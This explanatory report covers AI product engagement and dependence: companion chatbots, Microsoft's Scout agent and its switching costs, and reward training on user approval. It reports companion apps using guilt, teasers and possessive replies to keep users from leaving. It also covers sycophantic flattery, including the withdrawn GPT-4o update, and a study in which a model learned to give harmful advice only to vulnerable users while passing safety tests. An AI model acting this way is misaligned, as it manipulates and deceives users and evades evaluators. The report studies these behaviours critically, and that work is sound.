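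Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied partly on Meta's own words. The Associated Press reported that in his opening statement he quoted a message in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and called the staff "basically pushers". Reuters reported that he later questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about emails from 2014 and 2015 that laid out goals to increase the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg said the company had since changed its approach.

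The "pushers" message resembles the heading 404 Media found in the Scout plan, since in both, insiders used drug language about their own product, perhaps as a joke. The Scout heading is more official, because the head of the product put it in a plan, while the Meta employee was chatting with a colleague. But Instagram already had a huge number of users, many of them children, when Scout was still a pilot among Microsoft's staff.

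Zuckerberg's emails are more serious evidence than either phrase because they specify a measure and how much it should rise. The published parts of the Scout plan contain no such target. Lanier also had a plaintiff who said the product had harmed her, and nobody has publicly said that about Scout. An embarrassing phrase can make a jury more willing to believe the worst about a company's motives, but a plaintiff still has to prove negligence and injury.

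The verdict is also limited as evidence. It concerns one young woman, and jurors had to decide based on the testimony in front of them, not measure how a feature affects users in general. Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That position serves Meta's interests, though most researchers would probably agree with the first half of it.

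### A chatbot with a personality

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character with a name, a way of speaking and often a life story, so they don't need a feed. The character can draw on past conversations, for example to ask how yesterday's job interview went. A user who switches to another app has to start again with a character that has none of that history.

Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported in 2025 that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sold monthly subscriptions that included longer memory. Nomi and Replika also sold AI "selfies", in which the character appears to send the user a picture of itself.

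Some companion chatbots message people first. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to follow up with people who had recently exchanged several messages with them. In Eyal's terms, such a message is an ordinary cue, but a lonely person may find it harder to ignore than a notification about a stranger's video, because someone seems to have been thinking of them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on personality and memory. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions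 and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Over the month, the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship. Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, and in addiction the wanting can persist after the liking has faded. Kirk and colleagues saw a mild form of this pattern in 23 per cent of participants, who came to want the AI more while liking it less.

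That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Warmth added roughly one such person for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one. It had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People preferred a moderately warm model to the warmest one, so more warmth was not always better for engagement.

Much of a companion app's design seems to rest on memory, but memory mostly had no effect on how much participants liked the AI or how attached they became, even though they could easily tell whether their chatbot had it. One explanation the researchers offer is that a warm model seems to know its user even when it remembers nothing. A month may also be too short for memory to matter. Someone who has confided in a character for two years has much more to lose by leaving than someone who has had 20 short conversations.

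### Pressure at the goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the model said it had to go, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

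On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to farewells were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving early, some tempted the user with a secret or a photo, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. The phrase "real farewells" in the paper's abstract is misleading because no real user wrote the farewells, although the replies came from the real apps.

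The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They built a companion chatbot and asked 1,161 adults to talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but by less.

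People stayed because the teaser made them curious or, in some cases, because the more possessive replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many said so politely, even after the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

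In the last experiment, people read one of the farewells and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The possessive replies greatly raised that likelihood. The teaser, which had held people longest, had no detectable effect on it. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes the teaser tempting for companies.

These results are better evidence of annoyance than of addiction. An extra 82 seconds is not much, and it is natural to reply to someone who says they have one more thing to tell you. The experiment did not measure whether anyone came back the next day. It is also unclear whether the companies intended this, since a model that has learned from romantic fiction may produce clingy goodbyes without being instructed to. The paper does not establish whether the cause is training, prompting or something else. But a company that knows about the behavior and keeps it has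 still made a choice, and Flourish's results suggest it has an alternative.

### What heavy use goes with

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT that are still among the largest on the subject. One was a randomized trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes in full. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

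People talked with the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. For the same amount of use, however, they scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than people using text, by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. A design can therefore raise engagement without raising dependence, at least within a month.

In the result that made headlines, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well have talked more. Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT made the average person better or worse off.

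The study also measured fairly light use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than they had agreed to do for their $100, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who liked it least.

In the other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked at ordinary use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotion, such as pet names or requests for comfort, collected 4,076 survey responses, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Even in this group, most people almost never set off most of the classifiers, but a small number set them off in more than half their conversations.

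Averages can hide a group like that completely. A company could accurately report that its typical user treats the product as a tool, even if several thousand people treat it as their closest friend. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had drawn those people in or something in their lives had led them to it. Most of the study's researchers worked for or with OpenAI, though the results they published did not obviously benefit the company.

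Longer studies have started to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, and the main reason seemed to be that they spent less time with other people in person. The links were weak, and the researchers measured current use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Having friends move away, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and chat more.

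Routine seems to have mattered more than intimacy in whether people kept using the chatbot. Users who had worked it further into their everyday lives at the start had higher odds of still using it a year later (odds ratio 1.95). Using it mainly for companionship, or telling it personal things, made no significant difference.

Some evidence points the other way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on their social health or relationships. The researchers followed up four weeks after the study ended, and a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

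The study is small, and people assigned to use a companion may differ from those who seek one out. It is still useful evidence against the assumption that a humanlike chatbot must be unusually hard to stop using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes mixed evidence. It cites studies that link heavy companion use to loneliness and dependence, others in which chatbots reduce loneliness, and at least one that found no measurable effect. The best-supported view for now is that most people come to little harm, that a minority become strongly attached, and that nobody can yet say how much of that attachment the design creates.

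### When the companion goes away

In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that it was to blame for his suicide. Other families brought similar claims, and in January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of them. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said that the service would keep running and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The buyer would therefore hold what adults had confided to the platform's characters, in some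 cases over years.

Many ChatGPT users became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still a large number of people, and some of them described the loss as the death of a friend or partner.

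In Phang and colleagues' November 2024 survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. Replika's users had also described something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay from its app.

GPT-4o's users had grown attached to a product that OpenAI sold as a general assistant, which shows that a company can build a companion without intending to. But OpenAI twice took away the model that its most attached users wanted to keep, so AI companies do not always put users' attachment ahead of other concerns.

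### What carries over to a work agent

Several of these features make little sense in a product like Scout. An agent that sorts an inbox overnight has no feed to scroll or next video to play. It also doesn't need to delay a user's goodbye, because it keeps working after the user leaves. Microsoft could add a streak for consecutive days of delegated tasks, but an employer paying for the software would probably find it ridiculous.

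A warm personality would carry over to Scout more easily, since people also talk to it in ordinary language, but it may not achieve much. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful, and a worker who wants an expense claim filed cares mostly about helpfulness. Dull subjects don't necessarily keep people safe, however. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, longer use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence among people given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, than among people who could talk about anything.

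Notifications carry over almost unchanged to always-on agents, which have good reasons to interrupt their users, such as getting approval before sending an email. But an agent could also interrupt to offer help that nobody needs, and the user would have to read the message to tell the difference. Ranking could carry over too. If an agent chooses which suggestions to show first, its maker has to decide how to score them, and a company that counts accepted suggestions will get a different agent from one that counts hours saved. Nothing published about Scout shows how it ranks suggestions.

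The Scout plan most closely matches Eyal's last step, investment. Users would build up its "skill and tool ecosystem" through their own work, much as Snapchat users build up streaks, except that the skills are useful. The Character.AI survey suggests that this step deserves attention, because the people who stayed were those who had made the chatbot part of their daily routine. The test that Allcott and colleagues used on social media might not detect this kind of dependence at all. Instagram users accepted limits on their own use because part of them wanted to stop, but a worker who depends on an agent for the month's accounts may not want to use it less, and would find out how much they relied on it only when it was gone.

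## How an always-on work agent becomes hard to give up

Phase one of the Scout plan called for a "skill and tool ecosystem" that people would depend on every day. Microsoft's guides to the preview version show how that could happen without a feed or a streak. Users hand parts of their job to Scout one at a time, and if they leave, they have to take each part back or set it up again somewhere else. Most of the features are useful, and nothing in the guides suggests that Microsoft chose them to trap anyone. Memory, for example, makes an assistant more useful and also harder to leave.

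### What builds up inside Scout

Scout works across email, calendar, chats and files, so a worker can ask what a colleague has said about a deadline and get one answer drawn from all of them. The messages and files were already in Microsoft 365, but a rival agent would need the same access to be as useful, and in most companies only an administrator can grant it. A worker who wants to switch may therefore first need the IT department's help.

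Microsoft says Scout builds up a memory as it works, saving preferences, decisions and other details without waiting for the user to ask. In an interview on Microsoft's developer site, Werner said he had modeled this memory on his own, so that details he used repeatedly would stick and the rest would fade. After six months, an agent like this might have recorded that the finance director wants the figures before the explanation and that the Thursday call always runs late. A new agent would get both wrong until the user corrected it. Users may not know what to teach it, because they never asked Scout to learn most of these things, but they can read and delete the stored memories in Scout's settings.

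In the companion experiment by Kirk and colleagues, memory hardly affected how attached people became to a chatbot. Memory could matter more in a work agent, because people can value not having to repeat themselves even if they feel no affection for the agent.

A custom skill is a written set of instructions for one kind of task. Microsoft's sample skill tells Scout to go through the past week's sent mail, calendar events and finished tasks and write a status report arranged by project. The user writes the skill once, and Scout finds it whenever it is relevant. Shahine described this to reporters as users "codifying those patterns into memories and skills that persist in their agent", according to WeRSM's *Microsoft Scout Turns The AI Assistant Into A Persistent Work Companion*. Microsoft also plans to let outside companies build skills for Scout. If many do, users who leave will lose those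 skills as well as the ones they wrote themselves.

Automations are jobs that Scout runs on a schedule or when a condition is met, so the user no longer has to remember them. The July update, which Releasebot's *Microsoft Scout Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, added monthly and quarterly schedules, including requests such as "the last Friday of every month". A user who leaves Scout has to find all these jobs and then rebuild them or go back to doing them by hand. A quarterly job adds little to usage counts because it runs only four times a year, but it may cause the most trouble if it stops.

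Scout's heartbeat is a background check-in that repeats at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours, during hours the user sets. In *Sixty Days with Microsoft Scout*, Shackley describes keeping Teams on Do Not Disturb almost all the time while Scout scans Teams and email every 30 minutes. This setup stores little in Scout beyond one instruction and a log of past check-ins, but without Scout, Shackley would have to turn notifications back on or risk missing something urgent.

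Scout also accumulates permissions. Microsoft explains that before Scout sends an email or runs a risky command, it asks the user to approve, deny or "always allow" that type of action. If the user chooses "always allow", Scout stops asking about it. After a few months, the user has trusted Scout to take many actions alone, while a new agent would start by asking about everything, so it would seem more annoying than Scout even if it were better at the work.

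People other than its owner may also come to rely on Autopilot, Scout's successor. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes building an agent of this type with its own mailbox, Teams account, manager and place in the organization chart. Colleagues can write to it directly and get a reply in the same thread. If ten of them send it their documents every week, its owner can't drop it without disrupting their routines too.

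### Why dependence can grow while screen time falls

Suppose a project manager starts using an agent in March. She sets up two automations and talks to it for 40 minutes a day. By September she has 15 automations and spends only ten minutes a day with the agent, reading a summary and approving drafts. But if she lost it then, she would have to take back 15 chores, compared with two in March.

Microsoft's promise of "more time back" would be true for her, and the time she gained would be a large part of why she wouldn't want to give the agent up. The time people spend on a feed is at least a rough guide to how attached they are to it, but in her case, less time spent would go with a stronger attachment.

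*Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a small-scale example of the same thing from a demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference. An Autopilot had drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and queued them for its owner to edit. Checking them might take a quarter of an hour. Without the agent, an owner used to this would spend much longer on the messages, and colleagues would probably still expect the replies.

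### Switching costs, with an example

A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing suppliers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, explains that these costs can keep customers with a supplier after a better one has appeared, which gives the supplier power over them that it didn't have when they signed up. Suppliers know this, so they compete hard for new customers with low prices and introductory offers and hope to earn the money back later. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this early competition sometimes serves customers well enough, but they argue that lock-in more often weakens competition and favors companies that already have many customers.

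A simple rule describes when it pays to switch:

yearly gain × years of use > switching cost

In this example with invented numbers, a worker has used Agent A for a year and built 12 automations and eight skills. Agent B is better and would save her an extra half hour a week, or 23 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. The table shows how long switching would take her, first if she has to start from nothing and then if she can bring her files.

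| Task | Hours from nothing | Hours with transferred files |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and testing 12 automations | 12 | 6 |
| Writing eight skills | 12 | 2 |
| Correcting the new agent until it knows the job | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 12 |

Starting from scratch with B would take her 34 hours and save her 23 in the first year, leaving her 11 hours worse off, so she stays with A, the worse agent. A new colleague who has built nothing would choose B. Over one year, A could fall as much as 44 minutes a week behind B before switching would save her time.

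She may be thinking too short-term, since switching would leave her better off after about 18 months. But AI products change so quickly that she has little reason to be confident B will still be ahead by then. If another agent overtakes it after a year, she will face the same decision again. Fast progress should make people switch more often, but it also shortens the time they have to benefit from each switch.

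If her files transfer, the result reverses, even though neither agent is better or worse than before. She spends 12 hours to gain 23, so the move is worthwhile within the first year.

The example leaves out the risk that something goes wrong during the move. A worker who forgets to rebuild an automation that follows up on unpaid invoices could lose more money than 34 hours of their time is worth, and many people would stay to avoid that risk even if the calculation favored leaving.

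### What daily use, retention and intensity measure

Shahine's case for the ClawPilot pilot rested on daily use, retention and intensity. None has a single standard definition, but a small hypothetical group shows roughly what each measures.

Suppose 20 employees install an agent in the same week. Four weeks later, 12 of them use it at least once during the week and make 540 requests in total. An average of nine use it on each of the five working days.

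- Daily use is nine people, or 75 per cent of that week's users (9 ÷ 12).
- Four-week retention is 60 per cent (12 ÷ 20).
- Intensity is 12 requests per person per day of use (540 ÷ 45).

These figures would be the same in four different offices. In the first, the 12 people kept using the agent because it saves them time. In the second, it opens when they start their computers, and they type into it without much thought. In the third, their manager checks who is using it. In the fourth, they would rather use something else but are put off by the work of rebuilding their automations.

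The differences between the offices would show only if something changed. People in the third office would stop using the agent when the manager stopped checking, and those in the last would give it up if somebody offered to do the rebuilding for them. Real offices mix these reasons, often in the same person. Someone may start using an agent because a manager is checking, continue because it is useful, and stay after a better one appears because moving is too much work.

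Always-on agents can generate usage when nobody is using them, a problem Instagram doesn't have. A heartbeat that runs every 30 minutes from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. will check in about 18 times a day, or 90 times in a working week, even if its owner has forgotten it exists. If a company counts these runs, an abandoned agent can look heavily used. Shahine's list of measures included workflows, but the published passages don't show whether these included work Scout did in the background.

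The pilot's volunteers are a poor guide to ordinary offices, because people who like experimenting with agents are more likely both to install one and to keep it. Scout's builders were even less typical. According to the interview with Shahine and Werner, nobody on the team had a traditional executive assistant, and they all used prototypes throughout the day as part of the job.

If retention in the pilot really was high, it was probably because people found the app useful or new. They had volunteered rather than being told to use it by a manager, and the pilot was so short that few could have built much in the app that they would be sorry to lose.

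Microsoft says it evaluates the version of Scout it offered to customers on whether it completes the task, whether the result matches what the user meant, and how users rate individual answers. These measures come much closer to measuring Scout's value to users than a count of chats. But Microsoft has not published results for them, and none would show whether a satisfied user could stop using Scout.

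### The case for calling this ordinary usefulness

McCall (2026), in *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, calls the phase-one heading "candid shorthand" for the ordinary ambition of any software company, which is to become part of its customers' daily routine. There is a lot of truth in this. People use good tools every day and arrange their work around them because it helps. A carpenter who has built a workshop around one brand of saw would also find it hard to switch, and we don't call that manipulation. If Scout files expenses correctly for five years, the hours it would take to replace it mostly reflect how much work it has been doing.

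Some of Microsoft's controls also limit how much work people can hand over. During a heartbeat, Scout skips any action that would normally need approval, so the user still has to make many decisions. Organizations have to opt in to the preview, and administrators can restrict or disable the modes in which Scout acts alone.

Microsoft presents Scout's controls mainly as security measures, but a few would also help someone who wanted to stop using it. The automations panel lists every job and its past runs, so it could serve as a handover note. Users can also switch off an automation without deleting it and see whether they miss it. These controls don't stop Scout from accumulating memories and skills, and "always allow" gradually removes the interruptions that reminded users what Scout was doing for them. Still, looking through these screens twice a year would give users a much better idea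 of what they depend on.

Unlike the maker of a carpenter's saw, Microsoft can change an agent's features, terms or price at any time after the sale, and by then the user may have many reasons not to leave. Lock-in is mostly harmless while the supplier behaves well, so it is best to check whether leaving is possible before there is a reason to leave.

### Taking skills and memory elsewhere

Skills, which phase one named as part of the ecosystem, are probably the easiest thing to move from Scout to another agent. Each is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced this format in 2025 and later published it as an open standard, and OpenClaw also reads it. A user can copy the weekly report skill into another agent, which should at least be able to follow the instructions. The skill may still not work there, because the new agent needs access to the same mail and calendar,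 and a skill that relies on a tool found only in Scout will need rewriting.

Automations are harder to move. Microsoft's guide explains how to import them from GitHub, a site for sharing code, but not how to export them. A user can copy each instruction by hand and recreate its schedule or condition elsewhere, but this is tedious with 12 automations and easy to get wrong with 50.

The documentation is less clear about memory. The blog A Guide to Cloud lists a setting that lets users export Scout's memory, and recommends disabling it in organizations where people could use it to take sensitive material out. This is sensible because an agent's memory of how someone works may include what their clients said in confidence. But it may also be hardest for workers to take that memory with them when they leave the companies with the strictest security.

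Microsoft says it supports portability requests under its privacy standards. That may get a person a copy of their data, but the copy is only useful if another agent can read it. Since late 2025, Anthropic has let users of its Claude chatbot paste in memories from rival chatbots as text, which suggests that simple facts and preferences are not hard to transfer. But Werner's system also weights memories by how often the user needs them, and those weights would be lost unless the export included them.

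OpenClaw's open code gives companies a way to leave their vendor that most office software lacks. They can run it on their own computers with a language model of their choice, and it keeps its memory in ordinary text files that the owner can open, edit and copy. A company unhappy with Microsoft could in principle take its skills and run OpenClaw itself, but it would have to replace what Microsoft added, such as identity, security rules and the connections to Microsoft 365. Quickenden reports that OpenClaw Enterprise, a project to supply such controls as open source without tying customers to one vendor, was still at an early stage in November and suitable only for internal pilots. For now, running OpenClaw independently is more realistic for a company with good engineers than for a small accounting firm.

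Scout also lets users change the language model while keeping everything else. Microsoft lists the default model among the settings, and the July update made two of Anthropic's models easier to find. So a user who prefers a rival's model may not have to leave Scout. This makes users less dependent on the companies that make the models but probably more dependent on Microsoft, because their memories, skills and automations stay in its product whichever model is running.

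Autopilot may be harder to leave than the desktop version of Scout. Scout kept its automation instructions on the user's computer, where a determined user could at least copy them. Autopilot works in the cloud, with its own memory and workspace. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) covers setting up an agent, controlling it and tracking its cost, but it doesn't mention moving one to another company's product.

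### When the employer chooses the agent

Shahine told *Wired* that "Your company essentially hires your assistant", a remark McCall repeats. The company also decides whether to keep it. With Autopilot, administrators choose who gets access and whether the agent can act without approval, and they can see how much it costs and which groups use it most. If an employer has paid for the agent and can see who isn't using it, some managers will push people to use it more, and retention figures will then partly reflect that pressure.

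Most employees can't compare the two agents and decide for themselves, as the worker in the earlier example could. If their company has chosen A, the extra half hour a week that B would save them won't lead to a switch unless somebody in charge notices it, and the people who buy software often aren't the ones who use it most.

The company also faces switching costs. If 500 employees each needed 34 hours to move, the total would be 17,000 hours, much of it in the same few weeks. The total might be lower, because the IT department could convert a shared automation once for everybody. But a manager has to justify those hours in this year's budget, while the time is saved in half-hour increments over several years.

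Employees also have limited control over what the agent learns about them. Microsoft's Copilot app can now learn from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, and users and administrators can only turn this personalization on or off (Topedia Blog, *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization*, 2026). If a user edits or deletes a memory, the employer's retention policy can still preserve earlier versions of it (Asböck, *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory*, 2026). Both posts concern Copilot in general, and neither establishes that the same rules apply to everything Autopilot remembers.

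Scout stores its memory in the employee's work OneDrive, inside the employer's systems. People who change jobs normally lose access to that account and hand back the computer that holds their automation instructions. A worker might spend two years teaching Scout how she likes to prepare for meetings, then have to start again at her next company, even if that company also uses it. Her old employer would have good reasons to keep the memory, since it would be full of company business, but her own working preferences would be mixed in.

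An employee could also lose the agent without changing jobs. Administrators can disable Scout for particular people or groups, and a company may do this at short notice to cut its software bill. Microsoft (2026) has a manager decide whether to remove each agent that a company builds on Foundry, Microsoft's development platform, and lists the removal as irreversible. An employee can therefore depend on an agent she didn't choose and can't replace, with no right to keep it.

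## How training on user approval shapes what an assistant says

Scout's memory, skills and automations are built around a language model, which writes the answers. The model's developer may have trained it partly on whether people liked earlier answers. If so, the incentive to please users can affect what the assistant tells them, even in a product with no streaks or needless notifications. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

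### From a rating to a changed model

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and software scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. In a common version, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

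P(people choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If people often choose an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the assistant will learn to agree.

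A company can combine several aims in one reward. Suppose it wants good answers but also wants people to come back:

R = quality + w × predicted return

Here quality is a score out of 10, predicted return is the estimated probability that the user comes back the next day, and w is a weight the company chooses. Suppose a user asks for comments on a sales forecast that counts one large order twice. One answer points out the mistake, and another praises the forecast, missing the mistake. The numbers are invented.

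| Answer | Quality | Predicted return | R when w = 10 | R when w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 8 | 60% | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 18 = 26 |
| Praises the forecast | 5 | 75% | 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 |

Raising the weight from the lower value to the higher one makes training favor the flattering answer over the correct one, although neither answer has changed. The order flips when w passes 20, the gap in quality (3) divided by the gap in predicted return (0.15). This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery, as long as they treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction and give them a lot of weight.

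The flip also depends on people being more likely to return after flattery. If correct answers brought more people back, raising w would favor correctness. Setting w to zero doesn't guarantee honesty, because the quality score usually comes from human judgments, and people may rate an answer highly because it flatters them.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has tried something close to this on its own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They weighted predicted hearts at 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

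The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The 0.1 version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the 0.3 version received 28 per cent more. Hearts were rare, so the larger increase was from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent in the 0.1 version and 16 per cent in the 0.3 version.

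The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also started saying goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the version with the highest weight. In one conversation, that version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

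This is nearly the opposite of the companion apps that pressured people to stay when they tried to leave. Both versions that gave weight to hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that ignored hearts. Approval and engagement are therefore different signals, and a chatbot that improves on one may get worse on the other.

User approval and retention are still related. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. A 10-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, though people who already liked the product may have been more likely to do both. The researchers listed retention as a signal to explore in future, but warned that such long-term outcomes can be much harder to predict from a single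 answer. A company that wants people to return may find it easier to train on a quick reaction and hope that retention follows.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company knew something had gone wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

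In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new signal, together with other changes such as the use of memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

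The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the effect of each change. Its account makes it likely that the thumbs data contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

User approval helped to train the model, and OpenAI also relied partly on it to decide whether the model was good enough to release, so the review was unlikely to catch a fault in the training. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

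OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in these trials. A company could therefore favor engagement without including it in the reward, by training several models and releasing the one people use most.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials went well. It also seems to have changed its training. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. So training on reward signals, which made GPT-4o too agreeable, can also make a model less agreeable.

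OpenAI also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but this promise is harder to judge because the company didn't explain how it would measure satisfaction. The goal sounds better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but if OpenAI measures it by return visits, it will be adding the same term as in the sales forecast example.

### Training on users who reward bad advice

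Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what could happen if a company trained a model heavily on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. They used other language models to play the users and rate its replies, and retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

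In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to do it. The chatbot soon learned to encourage these users, even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total, and still gave everyone else suitable advice. It told the groups apart by cues in the users' background descriptions, such as a mention that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The results were similar when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

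Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. This is expected, since ordinary test prompts are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the bad advice. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data in some runs, improved the model's test scores but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much.

No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward harmful replies. The study shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how often people give it. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on little except user ratings. Meta's and OpenAI's models had other reward signals that counteracted user approval. However, a stronger model would probably be better at telling users apart, so the result still deserves attention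 from any company that personalizes its training.

### Whether people return to flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people. They first gave 11 models questions about personal problems and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these posts, although forum users had blamed the writer in all of them.

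In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 American adults recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

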